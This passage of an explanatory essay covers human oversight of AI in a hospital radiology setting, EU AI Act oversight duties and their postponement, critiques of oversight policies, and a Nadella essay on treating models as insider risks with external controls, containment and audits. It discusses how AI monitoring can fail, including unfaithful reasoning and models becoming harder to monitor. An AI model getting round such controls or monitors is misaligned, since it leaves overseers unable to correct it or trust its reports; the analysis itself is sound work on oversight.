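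No field data support the model, and it assumes that doctors are more accurate without the AI, whereas doctors in most of the recent trials did better with it. Where doctors do better with AI, heavy personal liability for following its advice could push them towards the less accurate option of deciding without it. A hospital could avoid this by covering the cost of errors itself whenever a radiologist followed the agreed procedure and recorded her reasons, whether or not she agreed with the AI. It could then recover part of the cost from the developer if the AI performed worse than promised.

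### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these tasks legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring, education and policing. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output.

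The European Commission's text of *Article 26* covers the organisations that use high-risk systems, such as the hospital. They must:

- choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support
- monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines
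- report serious incidents immediately
- tell workers before using such a system on them.

None of these duties applied in late 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them and softened the Act's rule on AI literacy:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Article 4 (AI literacy)** | Applies, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
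| **Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as hiring, education and policing** | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| **Articles 14 and 26, for AI in products such as medical devices** | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

A hospital that waits for the law before testing its AI could wait a long time. According to law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the 2028 date covers AI embedded in medical devices, which would probably include the hospital's scan reader. A system already in use before the deadline falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for products where other EU law gives at least equal protection.

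Article 4 of the EU's AI Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Organisations must now "take measures to support" its development, and the European Union states that they needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. It says the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones. The change may matter little for safety if literacy alone doesn't protect people from wrong advice. Flawed suggestions from ChatGPT misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy.

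The same result casts doubt on how much Article 14 can achieve by making people aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause the bias. A developer can warn radiologists about over-reliance, but only their hospital can give them enough time to act on the warning. Article 14 also mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, and it sets no test of whether overrides improve decisions.

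The law requires something close to uniform checking for one use of AI, identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Article 14 forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each caught 80% of false matches and their errors were independent, only 4% would get past both. The requirement makes sense because a false match can lead to an arrest, and checking one match takes far less work than searching a crowd. But national or EU law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistake may do the most harm.

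### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most people can't do what they require, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and when the person doesn't, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

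In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants read case files and made decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the score didn't make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity. If the radiologists at the hospital were no better than these participants at spotting an AI's errors, a promise that they review the AI's work on head scans would reassure patients but not protect them.

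Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports any human oversight it plans. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

One reply to Green is that oversight needn't be the only safeguard. The AI Act also sets other requirements for high-risk systems, such as rules on the data used to build them, and under Article 14 oversight is meant to address the risks that remain after those requirements are applied. This reply succeeds only if regulators enforce the other requirements and nobody uses the presence of a human reviewer to excuse a weak system.

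Other writers accept that people oversee AI badly and conclude that institutions should plan for it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* points out that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and proposes to address this through the design of institutions. The distrust in its title extends to the overseers, whom blanket distrust of AI leaves out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a multidisciplinary seminar, defines effective oversight as reducing both the risks from the AI and the risks people introduce by intervening. By that definition, a sceptical radiologist who overrules an AI's correct readings isn't providing effective oversight.

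These replies are compatible with most of what Green wants. The hospital can measure what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch, and refuse to count their review as a safeguard if the share is low. If they catch only half, the hospital's best plan prevents about 53 units of harm a week instead of 105, and an AI that seemed acceptable may no longer be. Imperfect review can still have good results. Breast screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it, even though radiologists miss some of the software's mistakes.

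Public approval is harder to apply in general. It suits a city deciding whether to use risk scores in its courts, where people disagree about what is fair as well as what is accurate. It would be too slow for every update to an AI system that reads medical scans, and delaying a better version could lead to deaths. A workable compromise might be for the public to approve the purpose and testing procedure, and for the hospital to publish each version's test results.

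### Accuracy and authority are separate decisions

Suppose the hospital's tests show that a new version of the AI misreads only 1% of chest scans, fewer than the radiologists do. Doctors would then have good reason to rely on its readings. But its accuracy on scans is not by itself a reason to let it send patients their results, cancel their follow-up appointments or change their records on its own.

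Part of the reason is that a person can still catch a wrong reading before anyone acts on it. With 600 chest scans a week, the AI makes six mistakes. If the doctor who sees the patient would catch three of them, perhaps because the patient is coughing blood but the AI reported a normal scan, then letting the AI act alone would mean three more uncaught mistakes a week. The hospital would have to weigh these against the time it saved.

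An accuracy test measures ordinary performance. It gives almost no information about what the AI would do if an attacker took control of it or a faulty update reached every scanner overnight. If an AI that only advises doctors has a 1% error rate and suddenly fails, they would probably notice the strange reports, but one with authority to act could send 600 false all-clears before anybody arrived at work.

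Conversely, a mediocre system can safely have authority over actions that do little harm and are easy to undo. An AI that moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue would be useful even if four in five of its alarms were false, as long as radiologists still read every scan and the other scans didn't wait too long. High accuracy may also justify authority when there is no time to check. For example, a rule adopted after the Überlingen mid-air collision requires pilots to follow their collision-avoidance system when it conflicts with a controller's instructions.

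Researchers often classify human oversight by the person's role. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" monitors and steps in for exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The hospital might keep a radiologist in the loop for head scans, where errors do the most harm, and on the loop for the order of the queue. It can change either arrangement without changing how much weight doctors give the AI's readings.

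### "Never trust, always verify"

Companies used to treat any program or person inside their network as safe. "Zero trust" security, whose slogan is "never trust, always verify", instead checks every request for access, regardless of its source or the sender's past behavior. This uniform checking was designed to permit use. A hospital that worked this way would give its AI its own identity, let it read scans and draft reports, and block anything else it tried to do.

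In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive applied similar ideas to AI in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argues that companies should treat every advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He says this isn't because models are necessarily malicious. His central proposal is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" by keeping the controls on a model's access and actions outside the model, where it can't tamper with them.

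Nadella lists seven principles. A company shouldn't depend on a single model for an important outcome, or let a model check its own work. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. Companies should continuously test the whole system, including how it copes with failures and attacks, and decide for themselves what a model may do. Audits shouldn't depend on the model under review. Companies should assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start, and they should promptly tell those affected when something goes wrong. Nadella compares containment to an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

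Checking every model's permissions, whatever its track record, is a form of blanket distrust, but it avoids the main drawbacks of the other forms. Staff can go on using the AI and give its advice as much weight as it deserves. Software can decide in a fraction of a second whether an AI has permission to change a record, so the hospital doesn't need to ration these checks. It does have to ration rechecks of scans, because each one takes a radiologist ten minutes.

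Nadella offers no evidence of how well his principles work in practice. Microsoft sells AI and security software, so it would benefit if companies adopted AI together with such controls. Some of the principles may also be hard to carry out. Nadella calls it non-negotiable that models show their reasoning, but admits that nobody yet knows how to make their output reliably faithful, and AISI has found that models are becoming harder to monitor. He also warns that using models to watch other models can leave a company with "nested black boxes". For example, a second AI could help the hospital choose which scans to recheck, but it would miss any error it shared with the first.

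Permission checks can't establish whether an answer is right. They would stop a compromised AI from sending false all-clears, but not from missing a bleed when drafting a report it had permission to write. A radiologist has to look at the scan to catch that error.
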